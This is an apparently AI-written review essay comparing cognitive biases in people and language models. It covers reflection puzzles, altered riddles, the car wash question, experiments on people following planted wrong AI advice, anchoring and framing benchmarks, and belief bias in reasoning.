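The clearest result from 2026 concerns Jev, a model that TypeSafe AI announced on 15 September, according to the conference profile *Jev CEO* (AI Engineer, 2026). A program sends Jev a description of a situation and a list of options, and Jev returns a probability for each option. It isn't an assistant and doesn't write text. TypeSafe calls it a "System One" model, after the fast intuition of dual-process theory, so one might expect it to give the tempting wrong answer to the bat-and-ball puzzle.

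Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues (2026), in *Are AI Decision Models Biased?*, gave Jev nine problems: Frederick's three, three verbal puzzles from a later version of the test, and reworded copies of those three. They ran each problem 500 times, half the time with the options in reverse order, and Jev chose correctly every time. The repetition shows that its answers to these problems are stable, but nine problems are too few to show how well it does on such puzzles in general.

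In *Code Owns the Simulation, Jev Owns the Evaluation*, Yang, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested Jev on all 150 problems that Hagendorff and colleagues had written. Jev solved 99% of them. It also solved 96% of control versions in which the tempting answer is correct, so it hadn't simply learned to avoid the obvious option.

Both studies listed the possible answers, whereas the people in the table above had to produce their own. A list makes the problems easier, because someone who sees "5 cents" can add up the prices and confirm it without algebra. Yang and colleagues argue that Jev is good at this kind of checking and bad at predicting things that the input doesn't contain. They tested it in a text game with household tasks such as putting a clean knife in a drawer. Jev carried a dirty knife straight to the drawer, because the task mentioned the drawer and not the sink. At steps where the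 commands that echoed the task were wrong, it chose correctly 36% of the time. When a program added what each command would lead to, that rose to 79%.

Familiarity could explain part of Jev's score too. Hagendorff and colleagues published their problems online, so the problems were no longer new by 2026. Imperatrice and colleagues tested Jev on a different classic problem, about whether a person is more likely to have a certain job or to have that job and also belong to an activist group. The second can't be more likely, because everyone who fits it also fits the first. Jev got the original right in all 500 runs and an edited version wrong in all 500. On 30 further problems of this kind, it was wrong 54% of the time. The researchers don't claim that Jev had memorized the original, but they could infer little from its perfect score there about how it would do on the other problems.

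### Altered riddles and the car wash

For general assistants, the closest recent evidence comes from riddles. In one, a cowboy rides into town on Friday, stays three days and rides out on Friday. The solution is that his horse is named Friday. In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) collected 30 riddles like this and removed the trick from each, for example by having the cowboy leave on Monday. They gave both versions to 100 people and to nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, without extended reasoning.

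| | Real riddles | Altered copies |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 84.9% correct | 50.7% correct |
| People | 50.5% correct | 80.5% correct |

People tended to miss the tricks in riddles, while about 91% of the models' errors on the altered copies came from seeing a trick that wasn't there. Memorization seems to be partly responsible. Given the first 40% of each real riddle, some models could continue up to 43% of the riddles almost word for word. Models did better on the riddles they had memorized but worse on the altered copies of those riddles.

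Some of the altered copies are odd questions, though. One describes a boat full of people with more than a single person on board and asks how that is possible. The question implies that there is a puzzle, so it is somewhat reasonable for a model to look for one. People did better with the same wording, but the researchers also dropped trials in which a person already knew the riddle, which they couldn't do for models. This makes the gap between people and models on the real riddles hard to interpret, so the gap on the altered copies is more informative.

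According to *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (2026), a user of the social network Mastodon asked four assistants in February 2026 whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. All four recommended walking, even though the car has to be there to be washed. *The Model Says Walk* (2026) measured the probability seven models assigned to each answer when they had to respond immediately. Six assigned a higher probability to walking in every phrasing of the question. Hiding or changing the distance moved all seven toward driving, so the short distance seems to push them toward the wrong answer.

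Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, built 1,145 questions on this pattern, each with an impossible plan buried under irrelevant numbers. Claude Opus 4.7 did best of 12 models and avoided 54.8% of the traps. GPT-5.5 avoided 45.5%, and in another 21.7% of cases it noticed the problem but went along with the plan anyway. These figures don't estimate everyday error rates, because the researchers kept rewriting questions until a strong model failed and kept the ones it failed on. On the trick questions in *BrainBench* (2026), GPT-4o scored 39.7% and GPT-5.4 scored 70.7%, or 74.0% with extended reasoning. Models are improving at this, and newer ones have already replaced those tested here. (Whether longer reasoning reduces other biases is a separate matter.)

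So the tempting answers that fool current models mostly differ from those that fool people. A person and an assistant should be able to catch many of each other's mistakes on these questions, if the person thinks about the question before accepting the assistant's answer.

### What people do with a wrong answer

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, tested whether people do. Across three experiments, 1,372 people solved seven problems in the style of the cognitive reflection test. Most had a chat window with GPT-4o, which they could use or ignore. Hidden instructions made GPT-4o give the correct answer on some randomly chosen problems and the tempting wrong answer on others, always with a short, confident explanation.

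In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 had access to the assistant. Those with access consulted it on slightly more than half of the problems. When they did, they followed its advice 93% of the time if it was right and 80% if it was wrong. People working alone solved 45.8% of the problems. People with access solved 71.0% of the problems on which the assistant was right, a gain of about 25 percentage points. They solved 31.5% of those on which it was wrong, a loss of about 15 points due to compounding.

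People with the assistant were also more confident. They rated their confidence at 77% on average, compared with 65% for people working alone, although about half of the advice was wrong. Participants who trusted AI more followed more of the wrong advice, and those who scored higher on a short intelligence test followed less of it.

Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", meaning that people adopt an AI system's answer with little scrutiny and stop reasoning for themselves. By their count, across all three experiments, people surrendered in 73% of the cases where they consulted the assistant and it was wrong. That figure is probably too high, because the assistant's wrong answer was the one that most people give anyway. Someone who had already settled on 10 cents before reading the assistant's "10 cents" would count as having surrendered. The fall from 45.8% to 31.5% is better evidence,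 because Shaw and Nave randomized who had the assistant and when it was wrong.

In the second experiment, some participants had only 30 seconds per problem. On a single problem without the assistant, they got 33% right, compared with 47% for those with no time limit. Under time pressure, people who used the assistant at least twice got 71% right when it was correct and 12% when it was wrong. These users chose to rely on it, so this comparison is less reliable than the one in the first experiment, but a correct assistant seems to have more than made up for the time limit.

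Some participants in the third experiment earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and learned after each problem whether they had been right. They rejected wrong advice 42% of the time, about twice as often as the other participants. They still did much worse when the assistant was wrong than when they had no assistant.

### How often an assistant has to be right

These effects give a rough idea of when access to an assistant is worth having. Suppose it is right on a share *p* of the problems. Access then adds 25 points on those and takes away 15 on the rest, so it helps on average when 25*p* is greater than 15(1 − *p*). That happens once *p* is above 15/40, or 37.5%. The same calculation with the exact percentages from each group gives:

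| Group | Alone | Assistant right | Assistant wrong | Break-even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% | 36% |
| Third experiment, no pay or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% | 31% |
| Third experiment, pay and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% | 53% |

Pay and feedback made people better at resisting bad advice, yet the break-even point went up. This happened because people also became much better on their own, so they had less to gain from a correct assistant and more to lose from a wrong one. Each person in the third experiment solved only one problem without the assistant, so the last two break-even figures could easily be off by ten points. But the direction makes sense, because an assistant can't help someone who never makes mistakes alone, but it can still mislead them.

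The 37.5% is a rough guide for other reasons too. The calculation assumes that the two effects stay the same whatever the mix of right and wrong answers. In the experiments the assistant was wrong about half the time. If it were almost always right, people would probably check it less, and each error would do more harm. Real assistants also don't err at random. Their errors do little harm if they are mostly on questions that people would get wrong anyway, but could do more if they are on questions like the car wash. The calculation also treats all mistakes as equally serious and ignores the extra confidence.

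Still, GPT-4's margin over people on these puzzles is very large. It solved 96% of the problems that Hagendorff and colleagues wrote. If the effects from the first experiment held at that accuracy, people with access to the assistant would solve about 69%, compared with 46% alone. This would be offsetting but not complementarity, because the assistant would do far better without them. In the experiment, people didn't use the chat on nearly half of the problems, so they couldn't benefit from its answers to those.

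### Taking over an error without the bias

Shaw and Nave told GPT-4o to give the tempting answer, so its error spread whether or not it had the human bias. Their experiments can't show whether a shared bias makes such errors spread more, because every wrong answer was a tempting one. They would have needed to compare these with wrong answers that tempt nobody, such as saying the ball costs 35 cents.

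Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, used questions on which people have no obvious bias. In five experiments, they asked 3,132 people about small visual details in films, such as the colour of an animated turtle. Participants could always decline to answer. Some could consult an AI model that the researchers chose because it nearly always got these questions wrong.

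In the first experiment, people declined to answer 36% of the time without the model and 6% of the time when they could consult it. In a repeat with advice written in advance, the figures were 44% and 3%. In the second experiment, access to the model raised average confidence from 30 to 76 on a 100-point scale, while the share of correct answers fell from 28% to 10%. When the advice appeared without anyone asking for it, people declined 1% of the time, compared with 35% without advice.

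Marcoccia and colleagues argue that this can't be sensible delegation because the advice was bad, but participants didn't know that. Someone who doesn't remember the turtle, and whose usual assistant is mostly right, has a decent reason to accept its answer. The experiments do show that people can adopt a model's error without sharing the bias behind it, if they have no better answer and no sign that the model is unreliable.

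Financial incentives alone did little to change this. When participants won 10 cents for each correct answer and lost 10 cents for each wrong one, they consulted the model slightly less often, and their share of correct answers rose from 10% to 17%. People without the model got 33% right under the same incentives. The researchers didn't tell participants which answers were wrong, so even careful participants had little information to judge them by.

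Feedback appears to matter more. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people answer questions about physics, probability, logic and facts, and then discuss five of them with an assistant. The researchers controlled the assistant's record by telling it which answer to argue for. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, an assistant with a perfect record persuaded them 67% of the time, and one that had always been wrong persuaded them 21% of the time. Without feedback, participants couldn't tell the two apart, and the assistant that had always been wrong persuaded them 48% of the time, compared with 38% for the one with the perfect record.

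Jones and colleagues also found that trust started high and fell when people saw errors, rather than growing as the assistant gave correct answers. This may help explain the results of Shaw and Nave's third experiment, which combined pay with feedback, so we can't tell how much each contributed. Outside a laboratory, people often don't get quick feedback. Someone who asks an assistant about a legal clause may not find out for years whether the answer was right.

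### Whether planted errors are a fair test

All three groups of researchers arranged for the AI system to be wrong, so their experiments don't measure how often people are harmed in ordinary use. A current assistant would rarely give the tempting answer to the bat-and-ball problem, and Marcoccia and colleagues found that GPT-5.5 and two other leading models often answered their film questions correctly, although all three failed the hardest one. None of the experiments shows that using an assistant makes people less accurate overall, and on the puzzles in Shaw and Nave's study it almost certainly makes them more accurate.

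The objection is weaker against the narrower finding that people often follow an assistant when it is wrong. To measure that, researchers need enough wrong answers from the assistant and must place them at random. Otherwise the assistant would tend to fail on the hardest questions, and researchers couldn't tell whether people did badly because of its advice or because the questions were hard.

Planted errors may be more or less convincing than natural ones. A model told to argue for a wrong answer might be less convincing than one that makes the mistake on its own. But natural mistakes can be easier to spot. Most people told to walk to a car wash, for example, would probably notice that they'd be leaving the car behind.

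The altered riddles would make a good test without planted errors, because models without extended reasoning already get about half of them wrong. People alone get about 80% right. If people using an ordinary assistant scored clearly below 80%, they would be accepting errors that they wouldn't have made alone.

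## Anchors, frames and base rates

The bat-and-ball puzzle has one right answer, so anyone can count the mistakes. Many everyday judgements, such as what share of a budget to spend on advertising, can't be checked this way. Psychologists study such judgements by altering a detail of the question that shouldn't matter and seeing whether the answer changes. When the answers are probabilities, they can also check whether those answers obey the rules of probability.

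### Four errors in people

Anchoring is the tendency for people's estimates to shift toward a number they saw earlier, even when the number is irrelevant. In Tversky and Kahneman's experiment, people watched a wheel of fortune stop at a number, said whether the percentage of United Nations members that are African countries was higher or lower than that number, and then estimated the percentage. *Capturing Failures of Large Language Models via Human Cognitive Biases* (Jones and Steinhardt, 2022) reports that the median estimate was 25% for people who started from 10 and 45% for people who started from 65.

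A framing effect is a change in people's choices when only the description of the options changes. In 1981, Tversky and Kahneman asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. One would save 200 people for certain. The other had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Given this description, 72% chose the certain option. A second group read about the same programmes described in terms of deaths. Under the first, 400 people would die for certain. Under the second, there was a two-thirds chance that all 600 would die. In this group, 78% chose the gamble.

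Base-rate neglect, as when a patient forgets how rare dengue is, also occurs in Tversky and Kahneman's cab problem. In one city, 85% of the cabs are green and 15% are blue. A cab hits someone at night and drives off. A witness, who identifies either colour correctly 80% of the time, says it was blue. People typically put the chance that it was blue at 80%, which is simply the witness's accuracy. Bayes' rule gives a much lower figure:

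(0.15 × 0.80) / (0.15 × 0.80 + 0.85 × 0.20) = 0.12 / 0.29 ≈ 41%

In 100 such accidents, 15 involve blue cabs, and the witness calls 12 of them blue. The other 85 involve green cabs, and the witness mistakenly calls 17 of those blue. So only 12 of the 29 reports of a blue cab are right.

Medical tests work the same way. Von Felten and colleagues use the example of breast cancer screening, where about 1% of women have the disease, the test detects 80% of cases, and 10% of healthy women get a false alarm. Only about 7% of women who test positive have cancer, but some doctors put the figure at 80%. The base rate can affect the meaning of a positive result more than any property of the test does. If a test detects 90% of cases and gives a false alarm for 10% of healthy people, someone who tests positive has an 8% chance of having the disease when 1% of people have it, 50% when 10% have it, and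 79% when 30% have it.

Jev's mistake about the job and the activist group is called a conjunction error. In the best-known example in people, Tversky and Kahneman described a woman named Linda to fit the stereotype of a feminist. People rated it more likely that she was a bank teller and a feminist than that she was a bank teller. *A review of possible effects of cognitive biases* (2018) cites one experiment in which paying participants cut the error rate from 58% to 33%, and another in which payment or feedback helped only if the problem was also made simpler.

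### How to score a bias in a model

To measure anchoring in a model, a researcher needs two versions of a question that differ only in the anchor. Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, wrote such pairs of prompts for 30 biases. In one pair, a marketing manager at a telecommunications company decides what share of a budget to spend promoting a new service, with options from 0% to 100% in steps of ten. The control version asks only for this share, while the treatment version first asks, "Do you intend to allocate more than 87% for this purpose?" The model answers the two versions separately, and the score is based on the difference between its answers. A positive score means the answer shifted in the direction typical of people.

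Malberg and colleagues built 30,000 such tests from 200 management scenarios and gave them to 20 models available in 2024. On a scale from −1 to +1, most of the biases were positive on average, including framing (+0.41), anchoring (+0.39) and loss aversion (+0.33). Two were strongly negative, including status quo bias, where the models preferred change.

Another large test used scenarios that psychologists had written. In *The Bias is in the Details* (2025), Knipper and colleagues collected 2.8 million responses from 45 models on eight biases. The models answered in line with the human bias between 17.8% and 57.3% of the time.

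Inconsistency can look like bias in scores like these. Malberg and colleagues also scored a program that chose options at random. Its average was about zero when they kept the plus and minus signs, because its shifts in the two directions cancelled. When they ignored the signs, it scored 0.54, well above the models' average of 0.36. Reporting only the size of the shifts will make a model that answers erratically look heavily biased.

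### Seven newer models on 30 of the same items

Kraishan (2026), in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, gave 30 of these paired items, five for each of six biases, to seven newer models from four developers. The models answered each version ten times, and the study made 12,350 calls in total. The score is the average shift in answers between versions, as a share of the answer scale.

| Bias | Typical pattern in people | Average score | Same direction in all seven models | Reliable across items |
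|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | Estimates move toward an earlier number | +0.16 | Yes | Yes |
| Framing | Choices depend on the wording | −0.34 | Yes | Yes |
| Loss aversion | Losses count for more than equal gains | −0.59 | Yes | No |
| Confirmation bias | Evidence for an existing belief counts for more | −0.14 | Yes | No |
| Escalation of commitment | People continue a failing plan they have invested in | −0.07 | Yes | No |
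| Availability | Things that come to mind easily seem more common | −0.04 | No | No |

Only anchoring went in the same direction as in people. Framing reliably went the opposite way. Three other biases also leaned the opposite way in every model, but five items were too few to show that this would hold for other items. For loss aversion, results varied so much between items that the true average could be anywhere from −0.91 to slightly above zero. The models were mid-range or older, such as Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1, so the results may not apply to the strongest models of late 2026.

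Kraishan suggests that developers may have trained models so heavily on human preferences that the models now err in the opposite direction. For loss aversion, Kraishan adds that always choosing the option with the best average outcome would produce the same pattern. If that is right, the loss-aversion score may not reflect an error.

A less interesting explanation for the reversals is that the two studies subtract in opposite orders. In its simplest form, Malberg and colleagues' formula is *k* × (control − treatment), divided by the larger answer, where *k* is +1 or −1, set for each item so that a human-like shift comes out positive. Kraishan's formula is *k* × (treatment − control), divided by the length of the scale. If a model answers 6 out of 7 in the control version and 4 in the treatment version, and *k* is +1, the first formula gives +0.33 and the second gives −0.33.

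Kraishan reports using *k* as the benchmark specifies. If the calculation followed the printed formula, a human-like framing effect would appear as a reversal. Anchoring could be unaffected because Malberg and colleagues' full formula can measure how far each answer is from a reference value, such as the anchor. This difference would explain why the two studies agree on anchoring but have opposite signs for framing and loss aversion.

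*CogBias* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides weak evidence in the same direction. Three older models answered judgement items from this benchmark, and their answers fell by 2.7 to 7.7 percentage points on average from control to treatment. Malberg and colleagues had tested two of those models, in a panel where most biases were human-like. The evidence is weak because the average combines several biases. Kraishan attributes the disagreement to newer models, repeated sampling or the choice of items, any of which could also explain it. Scoring one older model with both formulas would help to settle the question. Until someone does that, the framing result is poor evidence that models have reversed a human bias.

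### More reasoning and more estimates

The finding about reasoning concerns the size of the shifts, so it doesn't depend on their sign. Kraishan found reasoning models slightly more biased than versions that answered directly, but the difference of 0.03 could easily be chance. Longer reasoning didn't reliably reduce the shifts either, though the range of lengths was narrow. Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged at most 620 tokens (word fragments) of reasoning, and GPT-5.1 used about 117 whatever limit Kraishan requested.

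A budget allocation, unlike the bat-and-ball puzzle, has no answer that a model can check. Telling models to restate every number in the prompt before answering lowered anchoring on all five items, but only from about 0.16 to 0.15, and this too could be chance. General warnings may not help. In the three models Huang and colleagues tested, prompts meant to reduce judgement biases lowered accuracy by 4.4 points.

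Other studies have found mixed results on whether reasoning reduces anchoring. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (Jhang, 2026) cites two that found less anchoring in reasoning models, one of them in price negotiations. A third found that anchoring persisted in stronger GPT models even when they were instructed to ignore the anchor.

Jhang's own experiments, published in November 2026, tested a different remedy. When a person makes two guesses at the same quantity, the average is often more accurate than either one. Jhang asked models for five estimates, each with a weight for how likely it was to be right, and took the weighted average. One question described a keen hiker and birdwatcher and asked how likely he was to be a truck driver who belonged to a birdwatching club. GPT-6.1 Sol's direct answer was 2%. Its five estimates ran from 0.5% to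 5% and averaged 1.9%. A model produces all five estimates in one response, so they are not independent, and here averaging them barely changed the answer.

Jhang ran 45 tests planned in advance across six model set-ups, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. Eleven showed an effect in the predicted direction, but only one reached the size Jhang had set as the smallest that mattered, and that one was an increase in error. In a follow-up, asking for weights as well as estimates raised the average error by 2.75 percentage points on base-rate problems and by 2.05 points on framing problems. It also widened the gap between answers to two framings of the same facts by 3.88 points. Using the weights instead of a plain average made little difference, so the harm came from asking for them. A short step-by-step calculation worked far better on the base-rate problems, bringing the error close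 to its minimum.

### Base rates and conjunctions in models

Language models have long handled base rates better than people do. In *Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-3* (2022), Binz and Schulz found that GPT-3 avoided the usual error of neglecting the base rate in the cab problem, although it made the same mistake as people on the Linda problem. GPT-4 later interpreted screening tests correctly 94% of the time for common diseases and 93% for rare ones, according to PsyPost's *Artificial intelligence exhibits human-like cognitive errors in medical reasoning*. Yet in the same study, GPT-4 let irrelevant outcomes affect its judgement of a treatment, rating it as inappropriate in 85% of cases when the patient did badly and in none when the patient did well.

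Models used to make conjunction errors more often than people did. In *Do Large Language Models Show Decision Heuristics Similar to Humans?* (2023), GPT-3.5 chose the impossible answer in 18 of 20 trials, while 10 of 20 people chose it.

Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills (2026), in *Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5*, found a large gap the other way. They used data from 553 Americans who had estimated the chances that Donald Trump or Joe Biden would win particular states, shortly before the 2020 presidential election. Some questions were about one state and others about a combination, such as Biden winning both Ohio and Missouri. GPT-5 answered the same questions in the role of each participant. It was told to give first impressions and to respond as if it didn't know the election result, and it could see only its last seven answers.

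People gave a combination a higher probability than one of its parts in 58.5% of cases, compared with 18.8% for GPT-5. In 37% of their errors, people rated the combination above both parts, which GPT-5 almost never did (0.5%).

Both figures reflect more than bias. Rating a combination even one point likelier than a state counted as an error, so someone who thought the two were about equally likely could make one by moving a slider carelessly. People's answers may well have been imprecise in this way. The chances they gave Trump and Biden in the same state should have added up to 100%, but missed by 25 points on average, while GPT-5's were almost exactly right. GPT-5's error rate may also be higher than in normal use because of the role-play, the short memory and the request for first impressions.

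More recent error rates are lower still. In *OptimismBench* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini Flash 3 made no conjunction errors in English, while Claude Haiku 4.5 made them on 5% of items and Mistral Large on 10%. All five models did much worse on a different consistency rule, which requires estimates to move steadily in one direction as a dose increases. They broke it in 28% to 33% of tests. Imperatrice and colleagues' test of Jev suggests that low error rates on conjunctions may also depend on familiar wording.

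### Advice to do nothing

Omission bias is the tendency to judge harm from acting as worse than equal harm from not acting, and so to prefer inaction. *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) reports that models have a stronger omission bias than people. The first study, described in the preprint *Large Language Models Amplify Human Biases in Moral Decision-Making*, compared GPT-4, Llama 3 and Claude 3 with a representative sample of 285 Americans on 22 realistic dilemmas. The models usually endorsed inaction in the moral dilemmas, and a second study with 490 people replicated the result.

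It is debatable whether this is an error, since many people, including some moral philosophers, believe that doing harm is worse than allowing it. But Cheung and colleagues also found that every model in the second study except GPT-4o tended to answer "no" however the question was phrased, which no moral theory supports. People didn't show this tendency. If one user asks "Should I report my colleague?" and another, in the same situation, asks "Should I keep quiet about my colleague?", a model that says no to both gives them opposite advice. PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* reports that models showed both biases in more natural dilemmas too, while people did not.

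These models date from 2024 or earlier, but a more recent study found a related pattern. Seth Wynes, Aarya Shah and Victoria Milardović at the University of Waterloo presented policy trade-offs to six chatbots, sometimes as a new plan and sometimes as one already in place. According to ScholarPeer's *Chatbots Lean Toward the Status Quo* (2026), the chatbots favoured the plan about 70% of the time when it already existed and 34% when it was new. In one pair of prompts, a political staffer asks whether to make wind turbines pause during bird migration, and the chatbot advises against it. When the pause is already policy and the staffer asks whether to repeal it, the chatbot advises keeping it. Either a preference for existing policies or a tendency to answer no would explain both responses.

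### Why studies disagree

Contrary to the Waterloo result, Malberg and colleagues found that their models preferred change. They tested different models on different decisions, mostly in business, where asking about a possible change may imply that change is expected. Jhang points out that experiments on this bias often combine several cues, such as calling an option the current one, preselecting it, and implying that someone recommends it. A model could respond to any of these.

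Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that relabelling "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)" changed models' moral choices. They conclude that earlier findings about models' moral judgements don't hold up. A study that uses only one format can't distinguish a moral preference from a preference for a label. Cheung and colleagues varied how they phrased the questions, so their result is less vulnerable to this problem.

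Researchers also disagree about which details are irrelevant. When a user asks whether to spend more than 87% of a budget, the model might reasonably take the number as a hint about what the user has in mind. Jhang addressed this by presenting the same number either as the output of a random generator or as a figure from a reliable source. Only the random number is clearly irrelevant, and it may be sensible for a model to give the other some weight. In Kraishan's anchoring items, the number appears in a question like the one about 87%, so some of the measured anchoring could come from the model taking the number as a hint from the user.

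### When a biased user talks to a model

*Conditional Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (Weerasekara, Kamarthi and Isaacs, August 2026) tested whether a user who shows a particular bias brings out the same bias in a model. The study covered nine biases and eight models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and DeepSeek-V3. Each model answered paired items from Malberg and colleagues' benchmark in three conditions: with no earlier message, after a neutral user message, and after a user message showing one of the nine biases. The study tested every combination of a bias in the message and a bias in the test, with 300 scenarios for each combination.

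The neutral condition separates the effect of the user's bias from the effect of having a conversation at all. For the small model Llama-3.1-8B, the average size of the shift was 0.350 with no message, 0.436 after a neutral message and 0.401 after a biased one. Both kinds of message made the model worse, and the neutral one did so more. Without the neutral condition, the increase from 0.350 to 0.401 would have looked like an effect of the user's bias.

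Six of the eight models were more biased after a biased message than with no message. For most of them, biased messages again had a smaller effect than neutral ones. Weerasekara and colleagues suggest that an obvious bias in the conversation triggers resistance that the models learned in training. But their measure ignores the direction of each shift, so a message that merely made answers less consistent would also raise the score.

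Biased messages had no greater effect overall when their bias matched the one being tested in the model. In Llama-3.1-8B, they changed the model's bias by −0.020 relative to a neutral message when the two biases matched and by −0.026 when they didn't. The other models also showed no general advantage for matching pairs, and none of the messages changed anchoring much. The planning fallacy, which is underestimating how long a task will take, may be an exception. In one analysis, messages showing this bias increased it more than messages showing other biases did, in at least seven of the eight models. This may be because optimism about a schedule is easy to miss.

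For most of the biases, the user's bias didn't add to the model's. More often, the content of a biased message offset a little of the increase in bias that came from having a conversation. The test covers only one exchange, a language model wrote the users' messages, and the models were old by August 2026. It also measures only the user's effect on the model. Finding out whether the model's answer then makes the user more biased would require an experiment with people.

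### When the tool has the skewed base rates

von Felten and colleagues' dengue experiment did involve people, although its tools were conventional classifiers, one balanced and one trained mostly on dengue cases. The participants had read that the common cold was the "most prevalent human disease" and that dengue was very rare, with only six locally acquired cases reported in Europe.

Participants had no bias toward dengue, so the skewed tool created an error instead of worsening one. But they seemed to neglect the base rate of influenza. Advice from the balanced tool lowered the odds of choosing influenza over a cold by 18%, so it partly cancelled the human bias. Advice from the skewed tool left those odds almost unchanged, so the human and tool biases neither added up nor cancelled.

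The gradual drift toward dengue before each suggestion looks more like compounding. However, the researchers drew the patients from artificial data in which the three diseases were equally common. Choosing dengue more often therefore went against the base rates participants had read for Europe, but it didn't necessarily make their diagnoses less accurate.

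## Keeping the story consistent: prior beliefs and first answers

Wason's students held on to wrong guesses because they chose tests that could not refute them. People can also hold on to a belief when they have all the evidence, by judging each piece by how well it fits the belief. This is coherence-seeking, one of the tendencies that Rosenbacke and colleagues think people and models share. Language models similarly hold on to statements made earlier in a conversation, including their own.

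### Believable conclusions

Suppose that no addictive things are cheap and that some cigarettes are cheap. It follows that some cigarettes are not addictive, because the cheap ones can't be. Few people believe this conclusion, but the logic is valid. The claim that some addictive things are not cigarettes is obviously true, but it doesn't follow from the premises, because both would still hold if expensive cigarettes were the only addictive things.

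Belief bias is the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable instead of whether it follows. In *On the conflict between logic and belief in syllogistic reasoning*, Evans, Barston and Pollard (1983) gave syllogisms to 120 students in three experiments, usually within a short passage about current affairs. They told the students to assume that the passage was true and asked whether the conclusion followed. The table shows how often students said yes, averaged across the experiments and weighted by their size.

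| | Believable conclusion | Unbelievable conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Follows from the premises | 89% | 56% |
| Doesn't follow | 71% | 10% |

Students did pay attention to logic, since they accepted more valid conclusions than invalid ones in both columns. But believability mattered more, especially for invalid conclusions, where it raised acceptance by 61 percentage points. One explanation is that people check the logic only when they dislike the conclusion. Another is that they misunderstood the question and may have accepted conclusions that were merely compatible with the premises. Students in the third experiment were told to say yes if, and only if, the conclusion followed logically, and they still accepted 67% of the invalid but believable ones. So misunderstanding probably isn't the main reason.

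Most students also explained their answers aloud. Of those who did in the second experiment, 29 accepted a valid but unbelievable conclusion, and 24 of them mentioned both relevant premises. Only one of the 19 who rejected it mentioned both. The students who accepted the conclusion may have reasoned from the premises while those who rejected it didn't. Students in both groups may also have decided first and then mentioned whatever supported their decision. Evans and colleagues thought both happened.

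### Evidence that moves toward the verdict

A legal case has many more parts to fit together than a syllogism. In *Bidirectional Reasoning in Decision Making by Constraint Satisfaction*, Holyoak and Simon (1999) asked students to judge a fictional libel suit. A shareholder named Smith had posted a negative message about a software company, Quest, on an online bulletin board. Quest's share price collapsed, it went bankrupt, and the company sued him. The two sides disagreed on six points, including whether Smith had acted out of spite and whether the Internet was more like a newspaper, which is subject to libel law, or a telephone system, which isn't.

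Before hearing about the case, the students answered similar questions in unrelated settings. Holyoak and Simon scored the answers from −5 (entirely on Smith's side) to +5 (entirely on Quest's). Students who later ruled for Quest averaged 0.37 at this stage, and those who later ruled for Smith averaged −0.20. After the verdict, the averages were 1.42 and −1.56. The 48 students in the main analysis split 26 to 22, yet three-quarters of them gave one of the two highest confidence ratings.

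People who find Quest's arguments stronger will rule for Quest, so some difference after the verdict is expected. The correlation that developed between unrelated opinions is more revealing. Smith's motives have no bearing on whether the Internet resembles a newspaper, and students' initial answers on these two points were almost uncorrelated (0.03). After the verdict, the correlation was 0.47. Holyoak and Simon call such changes coherence shifts.

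To find out whether the shift came before the decision, the researchers had some students rate the arguments while waiting for another judge's ruling, which never arrived. Their ratings had already shifted. But these students had just said which way they were leaning, so the shift may have followed a tentative decision.

The shift may affect memory too. In a second experiment, students tried to recall the ratings they had given two weeks earlier, before reading the case. Those who had ruled for Smith remembered an average rating of −1.32, but their actual average was −0.30. Students who had ruled for Quest remembered their ratings accurately. With only 18 students, the difference could be due to chance.

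*Toward a General Framework of Biased Reasoning* (Simon and Read, 2023) explains coherence shifts with a network model. Each belief *i* has an activation *a*ᵢ, which is positive if the person accepts the belief and negative if they reject it. Each pair of beliefs has a weight *w*ᵢⱼ, which is positive if the two go together and negative if they conflict. The coherence of the network is the sum of *a*ᵢ*w*ᵢⱼ*a*ⱼ over all pairs. The activations change until this sum is as high as possible.

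Suppose a juror considers three of Quest's claims: that Smith's message was unfounded, that he was spiteful, and that the Internet is like a newspaper. Each pair of claims has a weight of 1, since all three support the same verdict, and each claim has an activation of +1 if accepted or −1 if rejected. A juror who accepts the first two claims and rejects the third has a coherence of 1 − 1 − 1 = −1. If the juror then accepts the third claim, coherence rises to 3, although no new evidence has arrived. Rejecting all three claims also gives 3, because the product of two negative activations is positive. The most coherent verdicts for Quest and for Smith therefore score the same, and the formula has no term for which of them is true.

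Later experiments support the idea that the verdict and the evidence influence each other. In *The Redux of Cognitive Consistency Theories*, a follow-up from 2004, people who changed their preferred verdict also re-evaluated the facts to match the new one. Simon and Read report that people who distort the evidence more are more confident in their conclusions. A confident juror may therefore believe that many separate facts support the verdict, even though the verdict has influenced how they see those facts.

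### Belief bias in language models

A content effect occurs when the subject matter of a problem changes how well someone solves it, although the logic stays the same. Belief bias is one example. *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (2025) credits Lampinen and colleagues with showing in 2024 that language models have content effects too, both in syllogisms and in another of Wason's puzzles, where the solver chooses the cards that could show a rule to be false. Other researchers found that models choosing from a list of conclusions favoured plausible ones whether or not they followed from the premises, and later that the effect extended to other kinds of logical inference.

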